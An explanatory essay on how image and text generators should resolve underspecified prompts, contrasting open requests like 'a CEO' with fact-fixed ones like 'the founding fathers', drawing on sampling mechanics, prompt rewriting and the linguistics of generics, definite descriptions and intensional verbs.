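# When a vague request calls for a range of answers and when it means one particular thing

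## Requests that leave the subject open

An underspecified request leaves open details that the answer must settle. Someone who asks for a picture of a doctor may not give a gender, age or hospital, but the picture will still show a person of some apparent gender and age in some setting. People routinely fill such gaps without noticing, and systems that generate text or images from written requests, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, have to fill them too. These systems sometimes repeat one stereotyped answer when many would fit, and sometimes produce a varied set when the facts rule out that variety.

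How much room there is depends on the request. Five short ones cover most of the cases:

| Request | What the words settle | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "a CEO" | One person, who runs a company | Gender, ethnicity, age, country, period |
| "a German soldier from 1943" | One soldier, the country, the year | Gender, ethnicity, age, rank, place |
| "a pope" | One holder of a particular office | Which holder, and so the century, the face and the origin |
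| "the founding fathers" | A group of particular people | Which of them appear, where, doing what |
| "name a Spanish-speaking country" | One country where people speak Spanish | Which of about twenty |

The first three requests are worded much alike, and none mentions gender or ethnicity. They differ in how much the facts about the world determine these details. Men and women of every background run companies, so nothing outside the phrase "a CEO" specifies the person's gender or ethnicity. The German army of 1943 consisted overwhelmingly of white men, so historical fact supplies most of what the second request omits. That is why there was an outcry when Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers in early 2024. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) recounts the episode.

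A request for "a pope" calls for a man, because the Catholic Church ordains only men, but it leaves his origin open. The popes of the first centuries included men from Roman Africa and Syria, and Francis came from Argentina. A request for "the Pope" means a particular living man. "The founding fathers" also refers to particular people with known faces, including Washington, Jefferson and Franklin, so an illustrator may choose the room and the light but not who was in the group.

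The fifth request, "Name one Spanish-speaking country", is for text and comes from Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025). *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* sorts tasks into eight categories according to what would make two answers meaningfully different. This request has many correct, easily checked answers, while the paper gives "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" as an example of a task with exactly one. But "largest" has two readings, which are easy to miss: Argentina is the largest by area and Mexico by population.

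### Underspecified, ambiguous, vague

In everyday speech, people might call any of these requests "vague". Philosophers of language draw finer distinctions, which matter here because each kind of unclarity has to be resolved differently.

A word is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) gives the example of a man who "picked up the bat", which could be a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. Whoever wrote the sentence meant one of the two, so a picture of the other is wrong.

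A word is vague when it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "is bald" as an example. "Tall" is also vague, and it needs a point of reference, which Hutchinson and colleagues note may differ between Japan and South Africa. An illustrator asked for a tall person can usually avoid the problem by drawing someone well above any borderline height.

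An underspecified word has a single meaning that leaves some detail open, which distinguishes it from an ambiguous or vague word. "Aunt" means a sister of one of your parents, without specifying which parent. Similarly, the encyclopedia's author, who has sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto, can clearly announce a visit to "one of my sisters" without telling the listener which city to expect. "A CEO" works the same way. A woman and a man who each run a company are CEOs in the same sense, and neither is a borderline case. "Bat," by contrast, is ambiguous because it has unrelated meanings in "fruit bat" and "baseball bat."

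The terminology varies across fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that cognitive linguists commonly use "vagueness" for what it calls generality, as in the "aunt" case. Hutchinson and colleagues use "underspecification" broadly enough to include ambiguity. In the narrow sense, an underspecified phrase has one clear meaning with details missing, which distinguishes "a CEO" from the ambiguous "a bat". A single phrase can also have more than one of these properties. "The founding fathers" is vague at its edges, since people can disagree about how far the list extends beyond the famous names, but that vagueness doesn't justify inventing members.

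Some answers that fit the words of an underspecified request are still wrong. "I ordered filet mignon" leaves open whether the meat should be raw or cooked, but a restaurant diner expects it cooked, unlike a butcher's customer. Pictures also have many unstated defaults. Hutchinson and colleagues note that people in images normally wear clothes even when the description mentions none, and that "a monkey cutting a cake" implies something to cut with. Other defaults vary with the reader's country, such as what counts as breakfast or which side of the car the steering wheel is on.

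Most omissions bother nobody. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) lists details to leave out of image requests deliberately, including gender, age, ethnicity, hair colour, viewpoint and time of day. Shorter requests leave out more. *Draw and Tell* (2026) includes a test on a hundred requests of one or two words, such as "a key" and "an ostrich", where the image model has to supply the setting, style and composition. Few users will object to the time of day the model chooses, but gender and ethnicity cause most of the trouble with the first four requests in the table.

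### From a request to an answer

A generative model is a program that has learned from many examples to produce new text or images. It fills gaps in a request by drawing at random from the outputs it could produce. The request determines the probability of each output, and the user sees the one that is drawn. Asking again or pressing a "regenerate" button, which is called resampling, makes a new draw from the same probabilities.

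For text, the draw happens in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formulation. If x is the request and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer, ending with a stop marker, then

P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose a model has written "The doctor took off" and gives "his" a probability of 0.9 and "her" 0.1 as the next word. That one draw settles the doctor's gender for the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature changes the odds by raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 2, "his" falls to 0.75, and at 0.5 it rises to about 0.99. High temperatures increase variety but reduce coherence, because they flatten the odds for every token,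 including the ones where only one choice makes sense.

Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, start from random noise and refine it into a picture step by step. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same request, so here too each output is one draw from a range of possible outputs.

Each answer is drawn independently, so nothing steers the second away from the first. Asking ten times may therefore produce ten differently worded versions of one idea. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a request for a short biography of a made-up historical figure. Although the request is very open, most of the invented people in the paper's example are named Elara.

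An open request does not guarantee varied answers. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) compares underspecified versions of programming tasks with the originals, using up to 25 samples. Answers to the underspecified versions were more inconsistent by a factor of 2.79 on average, but on a large fraction of these tasks the models still converged on a single interpretation. Running those tasks several times and looking for disagreement would not have shown that they were open.

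### Prompt rewriting

In many image systems, a language model first expands the user's request into a longer prompt, and the image model works from that. When Baum and Villasenor typed "generate a banana" into DALL·E 3, then OpenAI's image generator, the system first wrote a description of a ripe, whole, unpeeled banana on a white background. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the purpose as filling in interesting details when a request is relatively vague.

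Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* records that Microsoft retired its hosted version of DALL·E 3 in March 2026, but other image generators still rewrite prompts. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a similar tool for the company's Imagen models, on by default for several versions. OpenAI's current documentation has an example in which a user asks for a gray tabby cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The rewritten prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly, in a warm style. The style fills a gap in the request. Putting the scarf on the otter also resolves an ambiguity, because the original could mean that the cat has it.

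Rewriting is random, as Microsoft notes, so the same request can reach the image model in many versions. For example, an image model might draw a man for "a doctor" 90% of the time when the text gives no gender, but follow any gender stated in the text. If the rewriter adds "a woman" 40% of the time, adds "a man" 40% of the time and omits gender in the remaining 20%, the probability that the user gets a man falls from 0.9 to 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, even though the image model's own bias is unchanged.

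OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that automatically rewriting a prompt may change its meaning, and reported that early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human attributes to things that were not human. A rewriter can harmlessly vary ethnicity for "a CEO", but doing so for "the founding fathers" contradicts the request.

### Where a range can appear

People who argue about whether a system shows a range of answers are often looking for variation in different places. One place is within a single picture of several people. Baum and Villasenor found that DALL·E 3 expanded "a group of rich people" into a prompt that began with "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 resulting pictures showed some diversity. Without the words "a group of", the expanded prompt did not mention diversity.

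A system can also spread the variation over several pictures in one reply. The number of pictures is partly a product decision. OpenAI's API returns one image unless the programmer asks for more, while Imagen returns four by default, according to Google Cloud's *プロンプト書き換えツールを使用する*, the Japanese edition of the rewriter guide. Variation can also occur across separate replies to the same request, whether they go to one user or to many.

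A single portrait cannot show a range, because the one person in it will look like a man, look like a woman, or be hard to identify as either. Hutchinson and colleagues describe how one picture can avoid the choice by showing a stick figure, or a boss with their back to the viewer. They call this "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out". It leaves the choice open but doesn't show the options. Their alternative, "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", is a set of pictures that together cover the possible readings.

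One portrait of a male doctor doesn't show whether the model favors men. Four portraits are slightly better evidence. If a model draws a man nine times in ten and the draws are independent, all four portraits will show men with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If it draws a man half the time, the probability is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. Four men are therefore about ten times as likely from the first model, so seeing them is a decent clue that the model is lopsided. But the balanced model will still give one user in sixteen four men, and the lopsided model will include at least one woman about a third of the time.

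Larger samples show more clearly whether a model favors one kind of subject. Baum and Villasenor gave DALL·E 3 the prompt "a successful person" twenty times and got twenty people who looked white, male and young. A model that drew men and women equally often would produce all men in about one in a million sets of twenty images. Even a model that drew men 90% of the time would do so in only 12% of sets.

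This arithmetic assumes independent draws, but pictures in one reply need not be independent. If all four are generated from a single rewritten prompt that specifies a woman, all four will show women. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can generate several images from one prompt, and heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* reports that these can form a series of up to eight with consistent characters. If four pictures show the same doctor, there is only one draw, so the probability that all four show a man is 0.9. Dependence can also make a set more varied. The method in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* draws a large pool of candidate texts and then selects a set from it, favouring sets whose members are individually good and unlike one another.

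Users mostly don't see the range of answers a model gives, because an ordinary user asks once. Researchers who work with language models told Reif and colleagues that single outputs had misled them, and one had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to see the rarer answers. If a thousand people each ask for one picture of a doctor, and the model draws men nine times in ten, about nine hundred get a man and a hundred get a woman, and each picture is acceptable on its own. The imbalance appears only in the total, which users can't count but the company running the system can.

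## Kinds, particular individuals and "any one will do"

Nine hundred men in a thousand pictures of "a doctor" are a lopsided result only because the phrase leaves the choice of doctor open. It usually does, but phrases of this form have other uses that call for other answers. Compare three sentences about chief executives:

- "A CEO answers to the board."
- "A CEO I met yesterday was rude to the waiter."
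- "I need a CEO for this panel."

The remark about the board is a generalisation, so asking "which CEO?" misses the point. Linguists call this kind of sentence generic. The rude CEO in the waiter story is a particular person, so "which CEO?" has an answer, even if the speaker would rather not give it. Linguists call this reading of "a CEO" specific. The panel organiser has nobody in mind and will take anyone who runs a company and is free on Thursday. Linguists call this reading unspecific.

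Someone who asks for a picture of "a CEO" is normally in the organiser's position. The request is then unspecific rather than generic in the linguist's sense, so any CEO is a correct answer, and the user hasn't asked for one who looks typical. If the request were about CEOs in general, a system could reasonably work out what they are generally like and draw that.

Sorting phrases into just "general" and "particular" tends to lose this distinction. *Specifying Genericity through Inclusiveness and Abstractness Continuous Scales* (Collacciani, Ravelli and Bolognesi, 2024) describes an early scheme for labelling text, from the ACE-2 research programme. Annotators marked a phrase "specific" if it referred to a precise member of a category and "generic" if it referred to any member. Both the panel organiser's CEO and the CEO who answers to the board would have counted as generic.

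The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives two tests for telling a statement about a kind from one that any member of the kind could satisfy. The first is to swap in a wider category. "Tigers are on the front lawn" implies that animals are on the front lawn, but "tigers are striped" doesn't imply that animals in general are striped. Likewise, any picture that satisfies a request for a CEO also satisfies a request for a person, but CEOs answer to boards and people in general don't. The second test is to insert "usually". "A CEO usually answers to the board" means much the same as "A CEO answers to the board", but "I usually need a CEO for this panel" describes a different situation from "I need a CEO for this panel".

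### What a generic sentence is made of

Linguists divide generic language into reference to kinds and characterising sentences. Krifka and his co-authors made this division standard in 1995, and Krifka (2004) sets it out in *Bare NPs*. In "The potato was first cultivated in South America", "the potato" refers to a kind, the species. "A potato contains vitamin C" is a characterising sentence, which generalises over individual potatoes.

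A quick way to test whether a phrase can name a kind is to put "is extinct" after it. No single bird can be extinct, so whatever is extinct must be a kind. "The dodo is extinct" and "dodos are extinct" both work, but "a dodo is extinct" doesn't, unless the speaker means one variety of dodo. "A CEO" fails the test too, so "A CEO answers to the board" generalises over individual CEOs.

Varieties are an exception. Pelletier's *Generics* (2009) gives the example of a wildlife organisation that declares "a large cat" endangered, meaning a species. Requests can work the same way. "Name a big cat" invites the answer "the lion", and someone who gives the name of an animal at the local zoo has misunderstood.

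Most linguists analyse characterising sentences with an unpronounced element called the generic operator, written Gen. It works like "usually" or "always", relating two parts of the sentence. The restrictor picks out what the generalisation is about, and the main clause, also called the scope or matrix, gives the property. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use "A lion has a tail" as an example, and the formula builds up in three steps:

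1. The subject goes into the restrictor. "A lion" contributes a variable and a condition on it, lion(x), which means "x is a lion".
2. The rest goes into the main clause. "Has a tail" becomes ∃y[tail(y) ∧ has(x, y)], which means "there is some y such that y is a tail and x has y".
3. Nothing yet governs x. In "A lion always has a tail", the word "always" would do so. Without such a word, Gen fills the place by default.

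The result is

Gen x [lion(x)] [∃y (tail(y) ∧ has(x, y))]

or, in words, "if x is a lion, then typically x has a tail". The formula introduces y inside the main clause, so each lion gets its own tail. The sentence also contains two phrases with "a", and only "a lion" is generic. "A tail" means that there is some tail or other.

On this account, which Krifka traces to the linguist Irene Heim, "a lion" is not itself ambiguous. It always contributes a variable and a condition, and the rest of the sentence determines what happens to them. The same goes for "a CEO":

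| Sentence | Structure |
|---|---|
| "A CEO answers to the board" | Gen x [CEO(x)] [x answers to the board] |
| "I met a CEO yesterday" | ∃x [CEO(x) ∧ I met x yesterday] |
| "I need a CEO for this panel" (anyone will do) | I need: ∃x [CEO(x) ∧ x is on this panel] |

"A CEO" contributes the same meaning in every row, so those two words alone can't account for the difference. In a request for a picture, much of the difference comes from the verb.

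The philosopher David Liebesman rejected Gen in 2011, arguing that "tigers have stripes" simply ascribes stripes to the kind, much as "dodos are extinct" ascribes extinction to one. His theory is attractive because it needs no silent word, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few languages, if any, have a word that is only a generic marker. But the theory has trouble with "cats lick themselves". If the subject is the kind, the sentence should mean that cats lick cats, but it actually means that each cat licks its own body. The formula with Gen gets this right because the same x can appear twice in the main clause.

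The indefinite article also limits which properties a generic can express. "Madrigals are popular" and "a madrigal is polyphonic" both sound fine, but "a madrigal is popular" sounds odd. In *Definitional Generics*, Krifka takes up John Lawler's 1973 explanation that generics with "a" suit definitions and properties peculiar to the thing. "A CEO runs a company" sounds fine, but "a CEO is a man" sounds like a false definition, even to someone who knows that most CEOs are men. So even a system that wrongly treated "a CEO" as generic would infer only the job from the phrase, and nothing about gender.

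### True generics and fair samples

It is tempting to think that a true generic reports what most members of a kind are like. The standard examples don't fit:

| Generic | Do people accept it? | Share of the kind with the property |
|---|---|---|
| "Ducks lay eggs" | Yes | Fewer than half: mature females only |
| "Ducks are female" | No | About half |
| "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" | Yes | Under 1% |
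| "Books are paperbacks" | No | Over 80% |
| "Humans are right-handed" | No | Over 90% |

Every duck that lays eggs is female, so more ducks are female than lay eggs, yet only the sentence about eggs is true.

One family of theories replaces frequency with normality. On this view, "dogs have four legs" is true because any given dog would have four legs if things went normally for it. This explains why three-legged dogs don't make the sentence false, but it doesn't easily explain why "mosquitoes carry viruses" is true, since a normal mosquito carries none. "Ducks lay eggs" is also a problem, because normal male ducks don't lay eggs. A defender can say that the sentence is really about female ducks, but the same reasoning ought to make "ducks are female" true.

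Ariel Cohen's theory also uses probability but adds a comparison with other kinds. A generic can be true because a randomly chosen member is more likely than not to have the property, or because a member is more likely to have it than a member of comparable kinds. The sentence about mosquitoes is true in the second way, since a mosquito is more likely to carry the virus than another insect is. Sarah-Jane Leslie objected that if infected fleas multiplied until they outnumbered all other insects, the sentence would become false on Cohen's account, though people could still catch the virus from a mosquito.

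Leslie's own explanation is psychological. People accept a generic even when most members of the kind lack the property, if the property is dangerous, as with the virus, or characteristic of the kind, as with laying eggs. They may also accept it more readily when the exceptions merely lack the property, like ticks without Lyme disease, than when the exceptions have a different property instead, like hardback books or left-handed people. Experiments support the claim about danger, but according to the encyclopedia, the idea about exceptions needs more testing.

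A more recent model, by Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman (2019), gives frequency a larger role. In this model, a generic is true if the share of members with the property exceeds some threshold, but neither speaker nor listener knows the threshold. Suppose a listener thinks that in six animal kinds out of ten no members lay eggs, and that in the other four about half do. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that a share p exceeds it is p. On hearing "robins lay eggs", the listener therefore multiplies the probability of each share by the share itself, which gives 0.6 × 0 = 0 for "none" and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for "half". After rescaling these values to add up to one, the listener is certain that about half of robins lay eggs. "Robins are female" doesn't change the listener's beliefs, because the listener already expected about half to be female. The model predicts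 people's judgements very accurately, and it explains why a generic about a property that half the members have can be worth stating for one property and pointless for another.

These theories differ, but none lets a reader infer how common a property is from the truth of a generic. Someone who drew ten lions based only on "lions have manes" would draw ten adult males, but a real pride consists mostly of lionesses and cubs. True generics can't be combined to describe a typical member either. "Lions have manes" and "lions bear live young" are both true, but hardly any lion does both. Conversely, people reject "school teachers are female" while agreeing that most school teachers are women, so a fair sample of teachers would show a pattern that no accepted generic describes.

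Generics also distort people's estimates. Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman (2010) told people about invented kinds of animals. When told that 50%, 30% or even 10% of the animals had a property, people often accepted the generic, especially if the property was dangerous or distinctive. When told only the generic, people often estimated that 100% of the animals had the property. A generic that is accepted because it holds for a few members can therefore lead people to believe it holds for nearly all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a milder effect with familiar animals. People who correctly judged that similar numbers of ducks lay eggs and are female were still more willing to agree that a duck called Quacky lays eggs than that Quacky is female.

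### What "the" adds

A phrase with "the" usually presents its referent as settled. There are two main ideas about how.

Bertrand Russell's idea, from 1905, is uniqueness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) sets it out, "the F is G" amounts to three claims: there is an F, there is at most one F, and whatever is F is G. For "the Pope is asleep", with P for "is a pope" and S for "is asleep", this gives

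∃x (P(x) ∧ ∀y (P(y) → y = x) ∧ S(x))

Richard Sharvy extended the analysis to plurals in 1980. On his account, "the dogs" refers to the largest group of dogs under discussion, the one that includes all the others. Likewise, "the founding fathers" refers to everyone who counts as a founder and nobody else.

The other idea is familiarity. In "A man came in. The man turned on the TV", listeners take "the man" to be the one just mentioned, even though he isn't the only man in the world. Heim's 1982 dissertation compares a listener to a clerk with a file of cards. The clerk starts a new card for "a man" and finds an old one for "the man".

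Uniqueness explains why "the Pope" needs no introduction, but "the table is covered with books" is acceptable even though the world has many tables. Defenders of uniqueness reply that context limits which tables are under discussion. Familiarity explains the man with the television, but its defenders have to count the Pope as familiar through general knowledge. With enough such adjustments, the two ideas begin to look alike, and Coppock (2022), in *On Definite Descriptions*, asks whether anyone can tell them apart.

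Peter Ludlow and Gabriel Segal go further and argue that "the" and "a" have the same literal meaning. On their view, "the" only signals that the thing is already part of the conversation, and listeners infer that there is only one. They point out that most Slavic and Asian languages have no such pair of articles. Critics reply that the implication of uniqueness in "the author" is too persistent to be only an inference. Whoever is right about English, a Russian speaker who asks for a picture of a pope has no article to show whether they mean a particular pope, so they have to rely on context or further description.

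Philosophers have long disagreed about descriptions that nothing fits. Russell held that "the present king of France is bald" is false, because France has no king. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the speaker takes the king's existence for granted, so without a king the statement is neither true nor false. Requests make Strawson's view easier to appreciate. "Draw the present king of France" can't be false, since it isn't a statement, but the person asking has wrongly assumed that there is someone to draw.

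Even when exactly one person fits a description, a speaker may have no idea who it is. Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and definite descriptions*, distinguished two uses of definite descriptions. In the attributive use, a detective looks at Smith's mutilated body and says "The murderer of Smith is insane", meaning whoever did it. In the referential use, an observer at Jones's trial says the same words while pointing at Jones, who is raving at the defence table. The observer is talking about Jones even if Jones is innocent.

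Saul Kripke argued in 1977 that "the" has one meaning throughout and that the difference lies in what speakers are trying to get across. Someone who sees Johnson raking leaves, mistakes him for Jones and says "Jones is working hard" has still talked about Johnson, yet nobody concludes that the name "Jones" is ambiguous. This is a strong argument against giving "the" two meanings, but both uses remain, and they can call for different pictures. A courtroom artist at the trial who is asked to draw "the murderer" has to draw Jones. An illustrator who is asked to draw "the murderer" for the first chapter of a detective story, before anyone knows who did it, can choose the face or hide it.

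So "the" doesn't guarantee that the facts supply the details. "The first person to walk on Mars" describes at most one person, and nobody knows whether it will be a woman or a man. The facts settle far more about "a German soldier from 1943", even though the article is "a". Articles help to show how many referents a phrase has and whether the speaker treats them as known, but not how much those referents vary.

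### Having someone in mind

A speaker can also have a particular person in mind and still use "a". In a paper on English plurals from 1977, Carlson, in *A Unified Analysis of the English Bare Plural*, gives the sentence "Minnie wishes to talk with a young psychiatrist". Minnie may want to see one whom she has already picked out, or she may be content with anyone young and qualified. With "Esg" as his sign for "there is one", Carlson writes the two readings roughly like this:

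- One in particular: (Esg x) (young psychiatrist(x) ∧ Minnie wishes that Minnie talks with x)
- Any one: Minnie wishes that (Esg x) (young psychiatrist(x) ∧ Minnie talks with x)

The two readings differ only in whether "there is one" stands outside the wish or inside it, which logicians call a difference of scope. A picture request can be read in the same two ways. If a user types "a psychiatrist" while thinking of their own, the picture has to show that particular person.

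Janet Fodor and Ivan Sag argued in 1982 that scope is not a complete explanation. Phrases with "every" don't normally take scope outside an if-clause. "If every person I know is happy, then I will be happy" can't mean that each person's happiness would be enough by itself. But "If a person I know is happy, then I will be happy" can be about one particular person. Fodor and Sag concluded that "a person" is ambiguous, and that on one of its meanings it refers directly to someone, as a name does.

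The main difficulty is a set of readings that fall between the two. Kripke had already discussed the sentence "Hoover charged that the Berrigans plotted to kidnap a high American official". Hoover ran the FBI, and the Berrigan brothers were priests who opposed the Vietnam War. The sentence can mean that the brothers had chosen a particular official but Hoover didn't know which one. A theory that allows only two meanings can't represent this reading, and in Kripke's words, "no two-fold distinction can replace Russell's notion of scope."

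The same thing happens in ordinary commissions. An art director tells an illustrator, "The client wants a CEO on the cover." The client may have a particular CEO in mind without the art director knowing it, so the art director passes the request on in good faith as an open one. An illustrator who draws some other CEO has followed the instruction as given but disappoints the client.

Ludlow and Stephen Neale (1991) separate four situations in which a teacher might announce that "a student" cheated, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts:

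- The teacher describes the culprit so plainly, as the red-haired student in the front row, that the class knows who it is.
- The teacher saw who did it and won't give the name.
- The teacher has statistical evidence of one cheat and doesn't know who it was.
- The teacher has found that the answer sheet is missing and doesn't know how many students were involved.

Ludlow and Neale think the words always mean that at least one student cheated, and that the class works out the rest from what the teacher evidently knows and chooses to reveal. If they are right, analyzing the phrase alone cannot show whether a user has someone in mind, so a system has to look at the rest of the conversation. Fodor and Sag's theory gives little more help in practice, because a listener would still have to choose between the two meanings.

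In English, "a certain" is a fairly reliable signal that not just any one will do. "I need a certain CEO for this panel" can't mean that any CEO would be fine. But the phrase doesn't always point to a single individual. In "Every CEO dreads a certain meeting, the one with the auditors", the meeting is different for each CEO. "A certain" means that something fixes the choice, which can be the speaker's intention or a rule that links each CEO to a meeting.

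### Phrases that are hard to place

Some common phrases don't sort themselves by their article:

| Phrase | Available readings | What settles between them |
|---|---|---|
| "a CEO" | Any CEO; one the speaker has in mind; CEOs in general | The verb, and added details such as "I met yesterday" |
| "the typical voter" | A statistical summary; a person who stands for many voters | Whether the property can belong to one person |
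| "the doctor" | One known doctor; whichever doctor one goes to | Earlier mention; set phrases such as "go to the doctor" |
| "the tiger" | One known animal; the species; one animal standing for the species | Earlier mention; the predicate; the purpose, such as a field guide |
| "Vikings" | Vikings in general; some Vikings or other | Whether the sentence states a lasting trait or reports an event |
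| "a pope" | Any pope; one the speaker has in mind; popes in general | The verb and added details; the office limits the candidates |
| "the Pope" | The present holder; whoever holds the office at the time | A date, or a rule about the office |

No single person is "the typical voter", though the phrase looks like a reference to one. Philosophers know the same puzzle from "the average American", which *Semantics and ontology of The Average American* describes as apparently defective in its reference. Pelletier's example is "The American family contains 2.1 children", which is true of no family. An artist can't draw 2.1 children and has to choose a family that can represent the rest. Choosing a representative voter is difficult because someone with every typical feature can be unusual. If 60% of voters have each of five independent features, only 0.6⁵ of voters, or about 8%, have all five,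 so a row of figures with all five would misrepresent the electorate.

"The doctor" in "go to the doctor" breaks the rule of uniqueness, that "the" picks out exactly one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a speaker can naturally say that John went to the doctor and then add that he saw two doctors. Two people who have both "been to the doctor" needn't have seen the same one. Some linguists conclude that "the doctor" here refers to a kind, and that a visit to any member counts. *Descriptions, Ambiguity, and Representationalist Theories of Interpretation* instead gives phrases like this a separate "institutional" meaning, which preserves uniqueness for ordinary uses of "the". Under either explanation, someone drawing "a boy at the doctor" can choose the doctor's gender, age and face, just as they could with "a doctor". Adding an adjective removes the effect, since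 someone who went to "the tall doctor" saw a particular one.

"The tiger" can refer to the species or to one animal, and only the animal can be on the front lawn. In an intermediate use, a film crew reports that "in Alaska we filmed the grizzly". They filmed a bear or two, and Pelletier explains that each animal represents its kind. Field guide illustrations work this way, so when a field guide's editor asks for "the tiger", the request is about the kind. The picture should show the characteristic features, such as the stripes, whatever the particular animal looked like. One specimen may not be enough, which is why bird guides print the green-headed male mallard next to the brown female.

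This use also works only for kinds that people already recognise. "The Coke bottle has a narrow neck" is a natural generic, while "the green bottle has a narrow neck" sounds like a remark about one bottle. Pelletier notes that the right background knowledge can change this. If people knew that green glass preserved medicines, "the green bottle has saved countless children's lives" would work as a generic.

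Carlson's examples suggest that a plural without an article, such as "Vikings", never means particular individuals the speaker has in mind. "Minnie wishes to talk with young psychiatrists" can't mean that she has chosen which ones, but "Minnie wishes to talk with some young psychiatrists" can. Carlson explained this by treating plurals without an article as names of kinds in every sentence. In "Vikings raided the monastery", the verb then adds the meaning that some members of the kind did the raiding.

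Krifka thinks the evidence is mixed. If "potatoes" and "the potato" both name the same kind, then "the potato rolled out of the bag" should be able to mean that some potatoes did, and it can't. But if "potatoes" were simply the plural of "a potato", it should allow a reading with particular potatoes in mind, and it doesn't. He treats these plurals as basically neither kind names nor indefinites, but able to be interpreted as either depending on the context. On either theory, a request for a picture of "Vikings" calls for some Vikings or other, presumably more than one, and not for an illustration of what people believe about Vikings in general. Many people associate Vikings with horned helmets, which Vikings did not wear. That belief, however widely held, doesn't make the generic statement "Vikings wore horned helmets" true, let alone make the helmet part of the request.

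"A pope" has the same three readings as "a CEO". "A pope is elected by cardinals" is generic, "a pope I once met" is specific, and a request for a picture of "a pope" is normally unspecific. Because the grammar is identical, any difference between the pictures must come from facts about popes and CEOs. Popes are a restricted kind, limited by their office, while CEOs are an open kind, whose gender the description does not specify.

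## What a request to draw something asks for

A person can draw a pope without drawing any particular pope, just as a person can want to meet a pope without having a particular one in mind. In this respect "draw" is more like "want" than like "meet", because anyone who meets a pope meets a particular one.

In 1956, the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that someone who says "I want a sloop" (a kind of sailing boat) may want only "mere relief from slooplessness", not a particular boat. Graeme Forbes, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs*, marks this unspecific reading by adding "but no particular one". Oedipus can look for a member of his family, but no particular one. The added phrase doesn't work with "embrace", because anyone he embraces is a particular person.

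Philosophers call verbs like "want" and "look for" intensional. Their objects needn't exist. People can look for a fountain of eternal youth even if there isn't one, but they can only stumble across one that exists. Replacing one name for the object with another can also make a true sentence false. Lois Lane may be looking for Superman without looking for Clark Kent, though they are the same man.

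"Draw", "paint" and "sculpt" work in much the same way. The Norton Simon Museum's label for a picture of a dog by the seventeenth-century painter Guercino says that it "must be the portrait of a specific dog". This is worth saying only because "Guercino drew a dog" could also mean that he made one up. A photographer can't make up a subject, such as a dragon, the way an artist can, because a camera needs something in front of it.

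When the object begins with "every", "most" or "the", "draw" has to be about particular things, but "look for" does not. "Guercino drew every dog" means that he drew each of the dogs already under discussion. "Guercino drew most dogs" and "Guercino drew the dog" are also about dogs already under discussion, and none of the three can mean that he made the animals up. But Guercino can look for every dog his patron owns, to find the best one to draw, without having any particular dogs in mind. Likewise, a driver in an unfamiliar car park can look for the exit without having a particular exit in mind.

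Forbes points out that the words that rule out the made-up reading after "draw" also sound wrong after "there is". "There is a dog in the garden" is fine, but "there is every dog in the garden" is not. "There is" normally introduces something new, as an artist does when inventing a dog. "Every", "most" and "the" select from things the listener can already identify.

### From "drew" to "draw me"

These judgements are about finished drawings. A request adds a wish, because the person who types "draw a pope" wants a picture that doesn't exist yet, and wishes have unspecific readings of their own. Together, the wish and the verb give "draw a pope" three readings:

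- The user has one pope in mind, perhaps John XXIII: ∃x [pope(x) ∧ the user wants the artist to portray x]
- The user wants a portrait of some real pope and leaves the choice to the artist: the user wants that ∃x [pope(x) ∧ the artist portrays x]
- The user wants a picture of a pope, but no particular one, so the artist can make him up.

The last two are easy to confuse because the user has nobody in mind in either case. But an artist who chooses Julius II has to make the picture look like him, while an artist who invents a pope can give him any face.

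After "draw", "the" normally means that the picture needs a real subject. "Draw the Pope", for example, is a request for a picture of a real man, not an invented one. The request can still leave open who he is. During a conclave, an editor might order a drawing of the new pope for Friday's front page before anyone knows who he will be, just as a driver can look for the exit without knowing where it is.

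"Draw the founding fathers" rules out made-up people in the same way. "The" with a plural noun doesn't have to mean all of them, so a drawing of six founders around a table would satisfy this request but not "draw every founding father".

"Draw the typical voter" is a problem for the rule because it uses "the", yet an illustrator given this request makes somebody up. *Seemingly Indefinite Definites* offers a test. "Fred went to the store, and Alice did, too" can involve two stores, but "Fred went to the desk, and Alice did, too" has to involve one desk. Similarly, if Fred drew the typical voter and Alice did too, their drawings can show two different people, whereas if both drew the mayor, they drew the same person. The rule still holds if "the typical voter" names a type of person rather than one particular voter, as "the tiger" in a field guide names a type of animal.

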